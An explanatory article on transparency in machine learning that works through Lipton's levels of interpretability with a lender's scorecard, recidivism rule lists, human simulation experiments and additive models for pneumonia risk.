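# Model transparency and accountability: understanding a whole model and understanding its parts

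## What it means for a model to be transparent

Transparency, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works. It matters outside computer science because banks, employers, police forces and courts use models to make or guide decisions about people, and someone refused a loan or a job may want to know why and who must answer for it. Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Algorithmic Decision-making Processes* that transparency "can be a mechanism that facilitates accountability". People are accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to a person or body, such as a court or a regulator, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences.

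The claim is cautious, and Lepri and colleagues later question whether transparency is always enough. Testing the claim still requires a clear idea of what there is to understand, and they name the entire model, its individual components, and the algorithm that trained it. This division comes almost word for word from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a workshop paper criticizing researchers for repeatedly calling models interpretable without defining the term.

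### A lender's scorecard

In this field, a model is a learned rule that turns inputs into an output. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants. An applicant gets 2 points for an income above 30,000, 1 point for a record without missed payments, and 1 point for more than three years at one address. The lender approves anyone with at least 3 points.

The three facts about the applicant are the model's input variables. The point values 2, 1 and 1 are its parameters, meaning numbers inside the model that training has set. To train it, the lender collected records of old loans, each pairing the three facts about a borrower with what became of the loan. A program, the training algorithm, then searched for the point values that best separated the loans people repaid from the loans they did not. That program has now finished its work. What the lender applies to new customers is the model, and the model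 is a short sum:

score = 2a + b + c

where a, b and c are each 1 if the applicant meets the condition and 0 if not. The cut-off at 3 points is strictly a further item, a decision rule that the lender attaches to the model's output. The 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the parallel case of a spam filter, which discards a message once the predicted chance of spam passes a set level.

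Real credit-scoring models are larger but work in a similar way. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which also gives each input variable a weight and adds up the results. The inputs include the applicant's debt ratio and number of late payments. FICO cited interpretability as a reason for choosing the method.

### Lipton's three levels

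A whole model is transparent in Lipton's sense if a person could take the inputs and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation". Lipton calls this simulatability. The scorecard easily meets this standard. An applicant with an income of 42,000, one missed payment and five years at the same address gets 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 points and a loan, and anyone can check the result by hand.

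At the component level, which Lipton calls decomposability, each input variable, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation. The scorecard also meets this requirement. For example, the 2 means that a good income counts for twice as much as a clean payment record. The third level is understanding the training algorithm, which a person can do without being able to work through the model or say what its parts mean.

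Lepri and colleagues adopt Lipton's levels of transparency but drop some of the caution. Lipton tentatively suggested that one "might call" a model transparent if a reader can hold all of it in mind at once, while Lepri and colleagues call such a model transparent without qualification. Lipton also warned against accepting the component-level notion blindly, and argued that linear models and decision trees are not inherently transparent, since no reader can follow a large enough one. Lepri and colleagues omit both warnings. They also partly misplace the credit, citing other researchers for the component level and Lipton only in the next section, for a different point.

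Lipton's definitions don't make one level of transparency include another, so a model can pass the strictest test, simulatability, and still fail another. If someone relabels the lines of the scorecard A, B and C and hides what the letters stand for, anyone can still add up the points, so the scorecard is still simulatable as Lipton words it. But it is no longer decomposable, because nobody can say why B should be worth a point. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that adopted the three levels, nests them instead, so that every simulatable model also counts as decomposable. The relabelled scorecard is a counterexample unless simulatability itself requires readable inputs, as it does in the survey's entry for linear models.

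### Understanding the training algorithm

Lipton's example of transparency at the third level is the linear model, where a mathematician can prove that training will arrive at a single solution. A stripped-down lender shows what the proof amounts to. Let x be 1 for a borrower with an income above 30,000 and 0 for anyone else, and let y be 1 for a loan the borrower repaid and 0 for a default. Training looks for the weight w that makes the sum of (y − wx)² over all the old loans as small as possible. Plotted against w, that sum is a parabola opening upwards. It has one lowest point, at

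w = Σxy / Σx²

provided at least one borrower earned above 30,000. With these yes-or-no values the formula is just the share of better-paid borrowers who repaid. If 9 out of 10 did, w is 0.9.

Such a guarantee is useful because two analysts with the same records will get the same weight, and nobody can rerun the training until it produces a convenient model. When the lender retrains next year on fresh records, the procedure will again reach a single answer, which is the benefit Lipton had in mind. Lipton could point to no comparable guarantee for neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weights. Their training worked well in practice, but nobody could promise in advance that it would work on a new problem.

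If a clerk coded the outcomes backwards, training would still arrive at a single solution, this time 0.1, and the model would rate a better-paid applicant's chance of repaying at one in ten. Because the guarantee of a single solution holds for every set of records, it doesn't show whether the lender's records were correct. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section from an older edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, says that this kind of understanding requires knowledge only of the algorithm, not of the data or the learned model. The solution is also unique only for a given choice of input variables and measure of error. Molnar's later chapter *Methods Overview* points out that several models often predict about equally well but call for different interpretations, so proving that training picks one of them doesn't show that it is the right one to believe.

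Lipton called this level "algorithmic transparency", but the term has since taken on other meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the model rather than of its training. Policy writing uses the term more broadly. *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency*, an evidence review by Garrido (2023), applies it to source code, public registers of algorithms and model cards (short documents that describe a model). "Training-algorithm transparency" is a clumsier name for Lipton's level but a less ambiguous one.

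### Disclosure is something else

The word "transparency" is similarly ambiguous, even within the paper by Lepri and colleagues. In an early section, on discrimination, they describe transparency as openness and communication about the data and the mechanisms behind a model. Two sections later, it "refers to the understandability of a specific model". Openness, or more plainly disclosure, is something an organisation does by publishing information or letting people look, whereas understanding happens, if at all, in the person looking.

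A model can be disclosed without being understood, or understood without being disclosed. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) classes a language model as transparent when its developer has released the architecture and the parameters. By that standard Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion downloadable parameters, is transparent. Yet a person reading those parameters at one per second would need more than 31,000 years, and still wouldn't know how the model composes a sentence. The opposite case is a lender that keeps its scorecard secret, so that its own analysts understand the model completely but no applicant has seen it.

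Both meanings are still in use. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, observe that there is little agreement about what transparency means. At the level of the model, they put downloadable parameters and research into a model's internal workings in the same category. Grouping them could mislead readers if the first does not reliably lead to the second. *When Openness Fails* (2025) argues that it does not, because the terms on which a developer releases a system may fail to produce the effects people expect from openness, including transparency.

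Whether a model is transparent also depends on who is trying to understand it. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) define transparency relative to a particular party, such as a job candidate or an auditor, rather than as a property of the system alone. A system is transparent to that party to the degree that its structure can settle the party's legitimate questions. They deliberately leave aside whether the party could follow the answer, so their notion falls between disclosure and understanding. But understanding also depends on the party. A scorecard that is transparent to the analyst who built it may be opaque to the applicant, so the statement "the model is transparent" is incomplete if it leaves out to whom.

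### Why a model may be opaque

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity in machine learning sorts the obstacles to transparency by cause. Lepri and colleagues rely on it. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a philosophical commentary on the article, discusses each cause in turn.

Some opacity is deliberate. Google keeps the details of its search ranking secret, partly to stay ahead of competitors and partly because website owners who knew the details could manipulate their position. The lender could give the same two reasons, but the second is weaker for some lines of the scorecard. An applicant who learns about the address line may keep quiet about a recent move, while one who learns about the missed-payments line may start paying on time, which the lender ought to welcome. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that talk of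 gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, people can also end it. Lepri and colleagues suggest legislation that pushes decision-makers towards open-source systems, though they do not expect this to be easy.

A second cause of opacity is that most people lack the skill to read code. If the lender published its scorecard as computer code, most applicants would not understand it. According to the commentary on Burrell, much opacity would remain even if the source code of every algorithm in use were released. Better education would help, and so would independent experts who advise the people affected.

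The last cause is the method itself. Some models work with thousands of input variables and adjust their internal rules over millions or billions of examples, and the resulting rules do not resemble the steps of human reasoning. The lender would face this problem if it replaced its scorecard with a large neural network, and neither a new law nor a programming course would solve it. The main remedy Lepri and colleagues offer is to use an interpretable model instead, and to accept that it may predict less accurately.

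Several of these causes can be present at once. A court that orders the lender to hand over its neural network removes the secrecy, and an expert witness makes up for the judge's lack of training. The expert may still be unable to say how the network arrived at its output. Lipton's levels apply only to this last problem, because they describe what the expert would have to understand.

### Explanations after the fact

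Another way to respond to an opaque model is to leave it opaque and explain its outputs afterwards. Lipton treats such post-hoc explanations as a separate category from transparency. They provide information about the model without necessarily describing how it works. The best-known method is LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The input variables with the largest weights in the linear model serve as the explanation of the original output.

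LIME explains a model without examining its internals. This lets it work on any model, but it also means that its explanations hold only for cases similar to the one explained. For example, the lender turned down two applicants who each scored 2 points. The first earns 25,000, has never missed a payment and has lived at the same address for ten years. The second earns 60,000, has missed several payments and moved house last spring. If only one fact changes, the first applicant would be approved only with a higher income. The second would be approved with either a clean payment record or a longer stay at one address, but a change in income would make no difference. An explanation fitted closely to each case will therefore attribute the first rejection to income and the second to payment history and time at the address. Both explanations are correct for their own applicant, but neither describes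 the lender's rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be faithful near one input without being faithful to the model overall, and that features that matter overall may not matter in a given case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the explanation depends on which altered copies of the input the method happens to draw, so it is itself somewhat uncertain. Lipton worries that someone who tunes explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

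An account of a single decision doesn't have to be post hoc. The lender could send the second applicant the calculation itself: 2 for income, 0 for payments and 0 for address, for a total of 2. LIME offers a substitute when the real calculation is too long to send.

### Two meanings of "global"

Writers often sort explanations into "global" and "local". *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses a loan example to show the usual sense of these terms. A local explanation answers "Why did my loan get rejected?", and a global one covers the entire system. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines global interpretability as a grasp of the model's whole logic and of the reasoning behind all its possible outcomes. That definition combines two contrasts that the scorecard separates, one between the whole model and a part of it, and the other between all inputs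 and a single decision.

| | One applicant | Every applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the model | "Your income earned you 2 points." | "An income above 30,000 always earns 2 points." |
| The whole model | "You scored 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, so we approved the loan." | "We approve exactly those who earn above 30,000 and meet at least one of the other two conditions." |

The top right cell is the confusing one. A weight in a linear model is only one part of the model, and someone who knows it may know nothing about the rest, but it applies to every input. Lipton therefore says that linear models describe "global relationships", in contrast to a saliency map, which shows which pixels most affect a neural network's output for one particular image. The weight is global in the sense that it applies to all inputs, even though it doesn't describe the whole model. Molnar's textbook uses the heading "Global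 Model Interpretability on a Modular Level", which is accurate and shows that the word "global" is ambiguous on its own.

*Methods Overview* uses "global" in yet another sense, for methods that describe a model's average behaviour over a set of data. Averages can hide what a rule does. If all eight combinations of the lender's three facts were equally common, a clean payment record would raise the approval rate from 25% to 50%, but no individual applicant's chance would rise by that amount. A clean record changes the decision only for well-paid applicants who have moved recently, who are rejected without one and approved with one.

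Lipton's whole-model and component levels correspond to the rows of the table. A person with a grievance usually starts from the column for a single applicant, and other schemes have a name for that column. The abstract of *Transparency of What?* distinguishes "model transparency", about how the model functions, from "decision transparency", about the rationale for a decision. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose scheme Brännström and colleagues summarise, uses "run transparency" for knowledge of a program as it ran on a particular occasion. Lepri and colleagues do not mention single decisions when they set out their three levels. They introduce them a section later with LIME, whose explanations need not show how the model works.

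## Understanding a whole model

Simulatability, Lipton's test for understanding a whole model, is whether a person can work through every calculation the model makes for one input in a reasonable time. The person must follow the model's own calculations rather than guess the output, but can look at the parameters throughout and doesn't have to memorize them. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a week is about four orders of magnitude longer than a minute.

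Lipton offers this test to spell out another idea, that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once". But the two are different, since someone can fill in a long tax return correctly, line by line, without knowing how the tax system treats people in general. The difference is hardly noticeable with a small model, and the lender's scorecard is small enough to meet both standards.

### All eight applicants

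Three yes-or-no facts give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of applicant, and anyone can work out all eight scores in a minute or two.

| Income above 30,000 | No missed payments | More than three years at address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | approve |
| yes | no | no | 2 | reject |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | reject |
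| no | yes | no | 1 | reject |
| no | no | yes | 1 | reject |
| no | no | no | 0 | reject |

The lender approves three of the eight, and nobody without the income points can get a loan, however good the rest of their record. No line of the scorecard contains this condition. Income is listed as worth 2 points, as if other merits could make up for not having them.

The rejected applicant who earns 25,000 but meets both other conditions can add up 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and see that she is one point short. In doing so, she simulates the whole model for her case. To learn that she could not have been approved with her income, she also has to notice that she already has every other point on the scorecard.

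A reader can find the answer faster from the rule than from the table, because the lines other than income add up to 2 and the cut-off is 3. This matters because the table doubles in length with every yes-or-no input. With 20 such inputs it would have 1,048,576 rows, and a lender that used exact incomes would need a separate row for every possible income.

### Two measures of size

To use a decision tree, a person answers a question about a case, follows one of two branches depending on the answer, and repeats this until they reach a leaf, which holds the output. If the tree is 20 questions deep, no case takes more than 20 questions. But the number of leaves can double at each level, so the tree may have 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. A loan officer could work through the tree for one applicant in a few minutes, but looking at every leaf, at one per second without stopping, would take twelve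 days.

Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single output. The deep tree is simulatable in terms of computation but far too large to be simulatable in terms of total size. The definition as worded covers only the computation, although the phrase "contemplating the entire model" refers to total size.

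In a linear model the two measures coincide, because every calculation uses every weight. A linear model with 500 inputs takes 500 multiplications and about as many additions for each applicant. A neural network with three inputs, three hidden nodes and one output takes twelve multiplications. Each hidden node multiplies the three inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero, and the output node then computes one more weighted sum. A person with a calculator can do this in a few minutes. On either measure the network is more simulatable than the linear model, which supports Lipton's warning about large linear models.

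### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

The standard example of a real model that a person can hold in mind comes from criminal justice. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, predicted whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. They used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. One of their models reads, in full:

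- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

The first three lines all give the same answer, so their order makes no difference and the list reduces to three groups of people. CORELS, the program that found it, searches for the rule list that minimizes training errors plus a fixed penalty per rule. It discards sets of lists once it shows that none of them can beat the best list so far, and finally proves that no other list built from the same conditions scores better.

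Angelino and colleagues compared their rule lists with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes how COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and gives a score from 1 to 10. When a score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of re-arrest, COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time on average across ten test samples, compared with 66.5% for the rule lists. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from sample to sample, so the two were effectively tied. An even shorter list that used only age and prior offences did about as well.

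A model can match COMPAS's accuracy and still be only slightly more accurate than predicting that no one will be re-arrested. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had left out people screened too recently for a two-year follow-up if they had not been re-arrested, but kept those who had. Removing the 998 people wrongly kept lowers the re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. In the corrected data, COMPAS is right 65.8% of the time, and that blanket prediction is right 63.8% of the time.

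Accuracy is also a coarse measure. It reduces COMPAS's ten levels of risk to two, while a court or probation service may want to know who is at the highest risk. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, gave statistical models ten additional facts about each defendant in two other sets of records. The models' yes-or-no accuracy barely changed, but they got better at ranking people by risk. Two models with equal accuracy may therefore not be equally useful to a court or probation service.

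Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, raised a different objection. Its representatives wrote that Cynthia Rudin, one of the creators of CORELS, and her co-authors "conflate complexity of method, complexity of model, interpretability, and secrecy", and pointed out that the search CORELS uses to find a rule list is not at all simple. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that only the complexity of the finished model matters, not the complexity of the procedure that produced it. They are right about simulatability, because a person can work through the list without running the search.

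The criticism about secrecy is stronger. Rudin and colleagues report that Northpointe says COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs. If so, someone inside the company could perhaps simulate it with a calculator, and the comparison is between a published model and a secret one that may also be simple. The paper on CORELS has better evidence for simple models elsewhere. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and are far too large to simulate, did no better than the rule lists on the same data.

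Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are unsuitable for making policy because they are not causal and don't account for the consequences of different errors. Rudin and colleagues don't recommend using the list, but say that people can criticise it because they can see what it computes. For example, the list predicts re-arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no earlier offence, but not for a 19-year-old woman with no earlier offence.

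Newer methods search for optimal small trees in much the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tests one of them, along with six other interpretable classification methods, on 79 datasets. No method was consistently best, so success on the Florida data is weak evidence about other problems. The methods that search for small models also took longer to train. The paper compares only interpretable methods, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using a small model. It also classes decision trees as simulatable regardless of their size, but a tree with a million leaves shouldn't qualify.

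### One path through the model

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel objects that being able to trace one input to one output does not make a whole model transparent. A program might be too tangled to follow except for one easily traced path that immediately produces an error message. The rule list has the same weakness on a small scale. A clerk who looks up a 19-year-old man gets the right answer from the first line and can stop there without learning that prior offences matter. In the tree with a million leaves, the clerk would see at most 20 of about a million questions.

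This objection applies less to linear models, because every calculation uses all the weights. An applicant who adds up her score has seen the entire scorecard, although she may still miss its implications.

Creel allows that Lipton's ambiguous wording may require a person to be able to trace every path, but doesn't think even that requirement goes far enough. There may be infinitely many possible inputs, in which case nobody could go through them one by one. To be sure of covering every path, a person needs to know how the parts of the program fit together. This knowledge lets the person predict what the program will do with an input nobody has tried. For example, someone who knows that the scorecard's other lines add up to only 2 can rule out every low-income applicant without tracing any of them.

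*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) uses terms that fit Creel's point. It classifies simulatability, which Lipton places at the level of the whole model, as "local" interpretability because it concerns one input. It reserves "global" for understanding the entire model and all its decision paths.

### Procedures that outperform people

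Unlike Creel, who finds the test too easy, Matthew Barnett finds it too hard. In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay, he argues that a simulatable model can be no better than a human at its task, since a person who could carry out its steps would perform equally well. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose a move by trying out many possible continuations. Programmers understand the method perfectly well, but a person who could simulate it in reasonable time could play as well as the program, which nobody can do.

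The general claim is too strong, because people can follow procedures that do better than their own judgement. Lin and colleagues asked people to predict re-arrest for violent crime in a group where the rate was 11%, and told them the rate repeatedly. Those who got no feedback on their answers were right 60% of the time. Answering "no" every time would have been right 89% of the time, and anyone can simulate that rule. People can't simulate tree search because the calculation is too long, regardless of how well it plays.

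Barnett's remedy, which is still useful, is to separate decision simulatability (roughly Lipton's notion) from theory simulatability. To test theory simulatability, a person studies the algorithm for a few hours, hands back all the material, and must then be able to run the algorithm with a pen and blank paper, however long it takes. Taking the material away prevents the person from copying out a large table of weights. Tree search passes this test, but an ordinary neural network fails because, without the exact weights, the person would have no idea how it reaches its decisions.

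The two notions line up fairly well with the two measures of size. Tree search has a short description but a very long calculation, so a person can learn it but can't carry it out in reasonable time. The tree with a million leaves has a short calculation but an enormous description, so a person can run it from the page but can't reproduce it from memory. A person can both learn the scorecard and the rule list and carry them out in reasonable time. Theory simulatability comes closer to what Creel wants, but it has no time limit, so a person may understand a model in this sense and still be unable to check a single decision.

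### Simulation tested on people

Researchers can measure whether people can simulate a given model. Many studies use a looser test called forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output by any means they like. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, the main measure is the share of 20 test cases in which a participant correctly predicts an AI's hidden decision from an explanation. The study describes prediction as only one of several abilities that can indicate understanding. This caution is sensible because people can predict well without understanding the model. In the scorecard example, someone who believes that the lender approves everyone earning above 30,000 will predict seven of the eight decisions correctly.

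Slack and colleagues kept closer to Lipton's definition. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and confirmed that they had tried. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on invented data. For the logistic regression and the network, they filled in a worksheet that set out every multiplication and addition. Participants then had to give the new output after a slight change to one input, without blanks for redoing the sums. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time on either question.

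| Model | Correct output for the given input | Correct output after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

Participants did better than chance on the first question for all three models, but only slightly better for the network. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, only about a fifth of participants carried it out for the network, compared with just over half for the tree. On the second question, their answers about the network were no better than chance. These results give Creel some experimental support, because people could run the network on one input and still not know what it would do with a nearby one. Some participants also needed more than half an hour for the network, which few people would consider a reasonable time for one decision.

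Slack and colleagues also counted the operations in each calculation. People took longer when there were more operations, and with trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend with the other two models. Some operations are harder than others, but a plain count treats them all the same. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues surveyed 334 people about randomly generated formulas for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), collecting 2,672 multiple-choice answers. In one question, people had to choose the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine is about −1, so the answer is −41.

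They combined correctness with the respondents' confidence into a score out of 100 and fitted this formula to it:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4m − 4.5k

Here ℓ is the length of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation. n is the number of operations, m is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as a sine or a square root, and k is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation sits directly inside another. Adding one more variable to a sum lengthens the formula by two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine inside a cosine lowers it by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6 points, nearly ten times as much. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the fit accounts for only about half of the variation and half the questions concerned how a formula behaves as one variable changes. But they are some evidence that a long sum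 can be easier to follow than a short formula with nested functions.

A larger model can also slow people down without making their answers less accurate. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which people used sets of rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People took around 10 seconds longer with longer rule sets and around 20 seconds longer with rule sets that introduced new concepts, but there was no significant effect on the number of correct answers. The accuracy result is probably too favorable, because Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions and kept only 367 of their 900 recruits. Participants were quicker and more accurate at working out an output than at saying whether a change to the input would alter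 it.

In these experiments people had the model or its rules in front of them. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) also tested people from memory, which comes closer to testing whether they can hold a model in mind. Its 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Some learned a decision tree only two or three questions deep, some a set of weights, and some a mixture of the two. With the tree on screen, people were right 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even a tree with at most eight leaves is hard to apply from memory. People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view.

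Rawshan and colleagues then asked participants to change one attribute so that the AI would give the opposite answer. For wine, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts if they had learned weights and 26.8% if they had learned the tree. The task was difficult partly because the AI was a small neural network, and the tree and the weights only approximated it, agreeing with it in 90% of the test cases. A participant could move a wine just past the threshold given by the tree and still get the same answer from the network.

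## Understanding the parts of a model

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input variable, parameter and calculation in it has an intuitive explanation. Lepri and colleagues call this a "second and less strict notion" of transparency, after the idea of contemplating the whole model at once. It is less strict at least about size. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. It has 4,456 terms, and a doctor can read each of them as a graph. Reading them all would take 74 hours at a minute per graph, and nobody could then keep them all in mind, but decomposability doesn't require that.

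However, decomposability is the stricter test of meaning, which is why the relabelled scorecard fails it. Lipton points out that the inputs must be interpretable, which rules out some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs. For example, the lender might replace the address line with a "stability index" that a data company computes from hundreds of details of a person's phone use. The new line would be as short as the old one, perhaps 1 point for an index above 60. But an applicant who asked what the index measures, or why 60 is a good value, would get no intuitive answer.

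Lipton doesn't say how to test whether an explanation is intuitive. Virgolin and colleagues found no agreed measure, so their survey asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One question asked about 5√sin(x − 3.14) for x between −1 and 1. The right answer is that the formula is bounded but not always defined, because the sine is negative when x is positive and a negative number has no real square root. They pooled these answers with those about simulatability, so their fitted formula can't show which kind of question people find harder.

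### Reading a weight

A weight in a linear model is the amount by which the output changes when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. It doesn't measure the input's importance, because its size depends on the input's units. If a lender records income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the weight on income becomes 1,000 times as large, but the scores stay the same.

A weight also depends on which other inputs the model includes. Lipton's example is that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes facts such as old age. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

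| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 old people | 16 of 80 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 100 young people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All 200 people | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people get flu less often in both age groups, but more often overall, because most of them are old and old people get more flu. Let v be 1 for a vaccinated person and a be 1 for an old person, and 0 otherwise. The linear model that best fits the data without age is

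chance of flu = 0.14 + 0.03v

and with age it is

chance of flu = 0.105 − 0.075v + 0.175a

The difference between the two vaccination weights comes entirely from age. Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a gap of 0.6. Being old adds 0.175 to the chance of flu, so leaving age out of the model raises the vaccination weight by 0.6 × 0.175 = 0.105, from −0.075 to 0.03.

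Both weights are correctly calculated. An analyst who has only vaccination records and wants to predict who in this population will get flu should use the first model, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. The statement "vaccination has a weight of 0.03" is therefore incomplete without a list of the model's other inputs.

### Curves in place of weights

A single weight also makes every extra year of age count the same, which is rarely realistic. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

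g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In this equation, y is the outcome, for example 1 if a patient dies and 0 if not, and E[y] is its expected value, in this case the probability of death. The baseline is b₀, and each f is a curve learned for one input variable. The link function g converts the probability p to a scale on which contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

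Each curve shows an input's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out that these graphs, unlike LIME's explanations, describe exactly how the model computes a prediction. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A value above zero then means that the input raises the predicted risk.

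Their best-known model predicts death from pneumonia. A baseline risk of about 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to the age of 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a full point. If a fever adds exactly 1 and every other curve contributes nothing, the predicted risks are:

| | No contribution from temperature | Fever above 41.5°C |
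|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 | 8% | 19% |
| Aged 86 | 14% | 30% |

The fever adds the same amount to both patients' log-odds, but it raises the younger patient's risk by 11 percentage points and the older patient's by 16. The temperature graph alone shows only the effect on log-odds.

A curve can also look informative where there is no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data support the curve's shape in that range. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies additive models to genetic sequences, sensibly recommends finding where the curve changes and then checking how many cases support each change.

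Caruana and colleagues retrained their model on 100 random resamples of the patients and drew the spread of the results as error bars. The age curve jumps slightly at 67, where the bars are fairly narrow, and the researchers suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance and access to care. They doubt that a drop after 100 is real, because very few patients were that old. This kind of check takes a lot of computation, which Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue makes it hard to know which inputs really matter. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, they derive a way to estimate the uncertainty without resampling. These machines are a popular kind of additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees.

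### Terms for pairs of inputs

The flu model with age gives vaccination the same weight, −0.075, for everyone. In the data, however, vaccination goes with a 10-point reduction for old people and a 5-point reduction for young people. Adding a term for the combination of the two inputs solves this:

chance of flu = 0.10 − 0.05v + 0.20a − 0.05va

This formula reproduces all four rates exactly, but it is harder to read. The weight on v now applies only to young people, so a reader interested in old people has to add the last term to it.

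In an additive model, a pairwise term is a function fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), which people usually read from a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 input variables and 1,035 possible pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues kept ten. One combines age and cancer. This term declines with age among patients with cancer and rises with age among the others, a pattern that two separate curves could not represent.

Not all pairwise terms are this clear. Koike (2026) says in *BAM* that the heat maps common methods produce are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs, so the restriction seems to lose some of the accuracy that pairs provide.

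Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, call decomposability "necessary yet insufficient" for insurance, where they want to know exactly what each input contributes to a prediction. They therefore require a model to be a sum of curves and pairwise terms. This adds to Lipton's definition, because every question in a decision tree can have a plain explanation even though the tree doesn't assign a separate contribution to each input. They exclude terms for three or more inputs because nobody can draw them so that they are easy to read.

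### The cost in accuracy

Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The score was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.854 for the additive model and 0.858 for the additive model with pairs of features. The better of two less readable methods scored 0.849. A neural network from an earlier study had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the additive model closed most of that gap, but perhaps not all.

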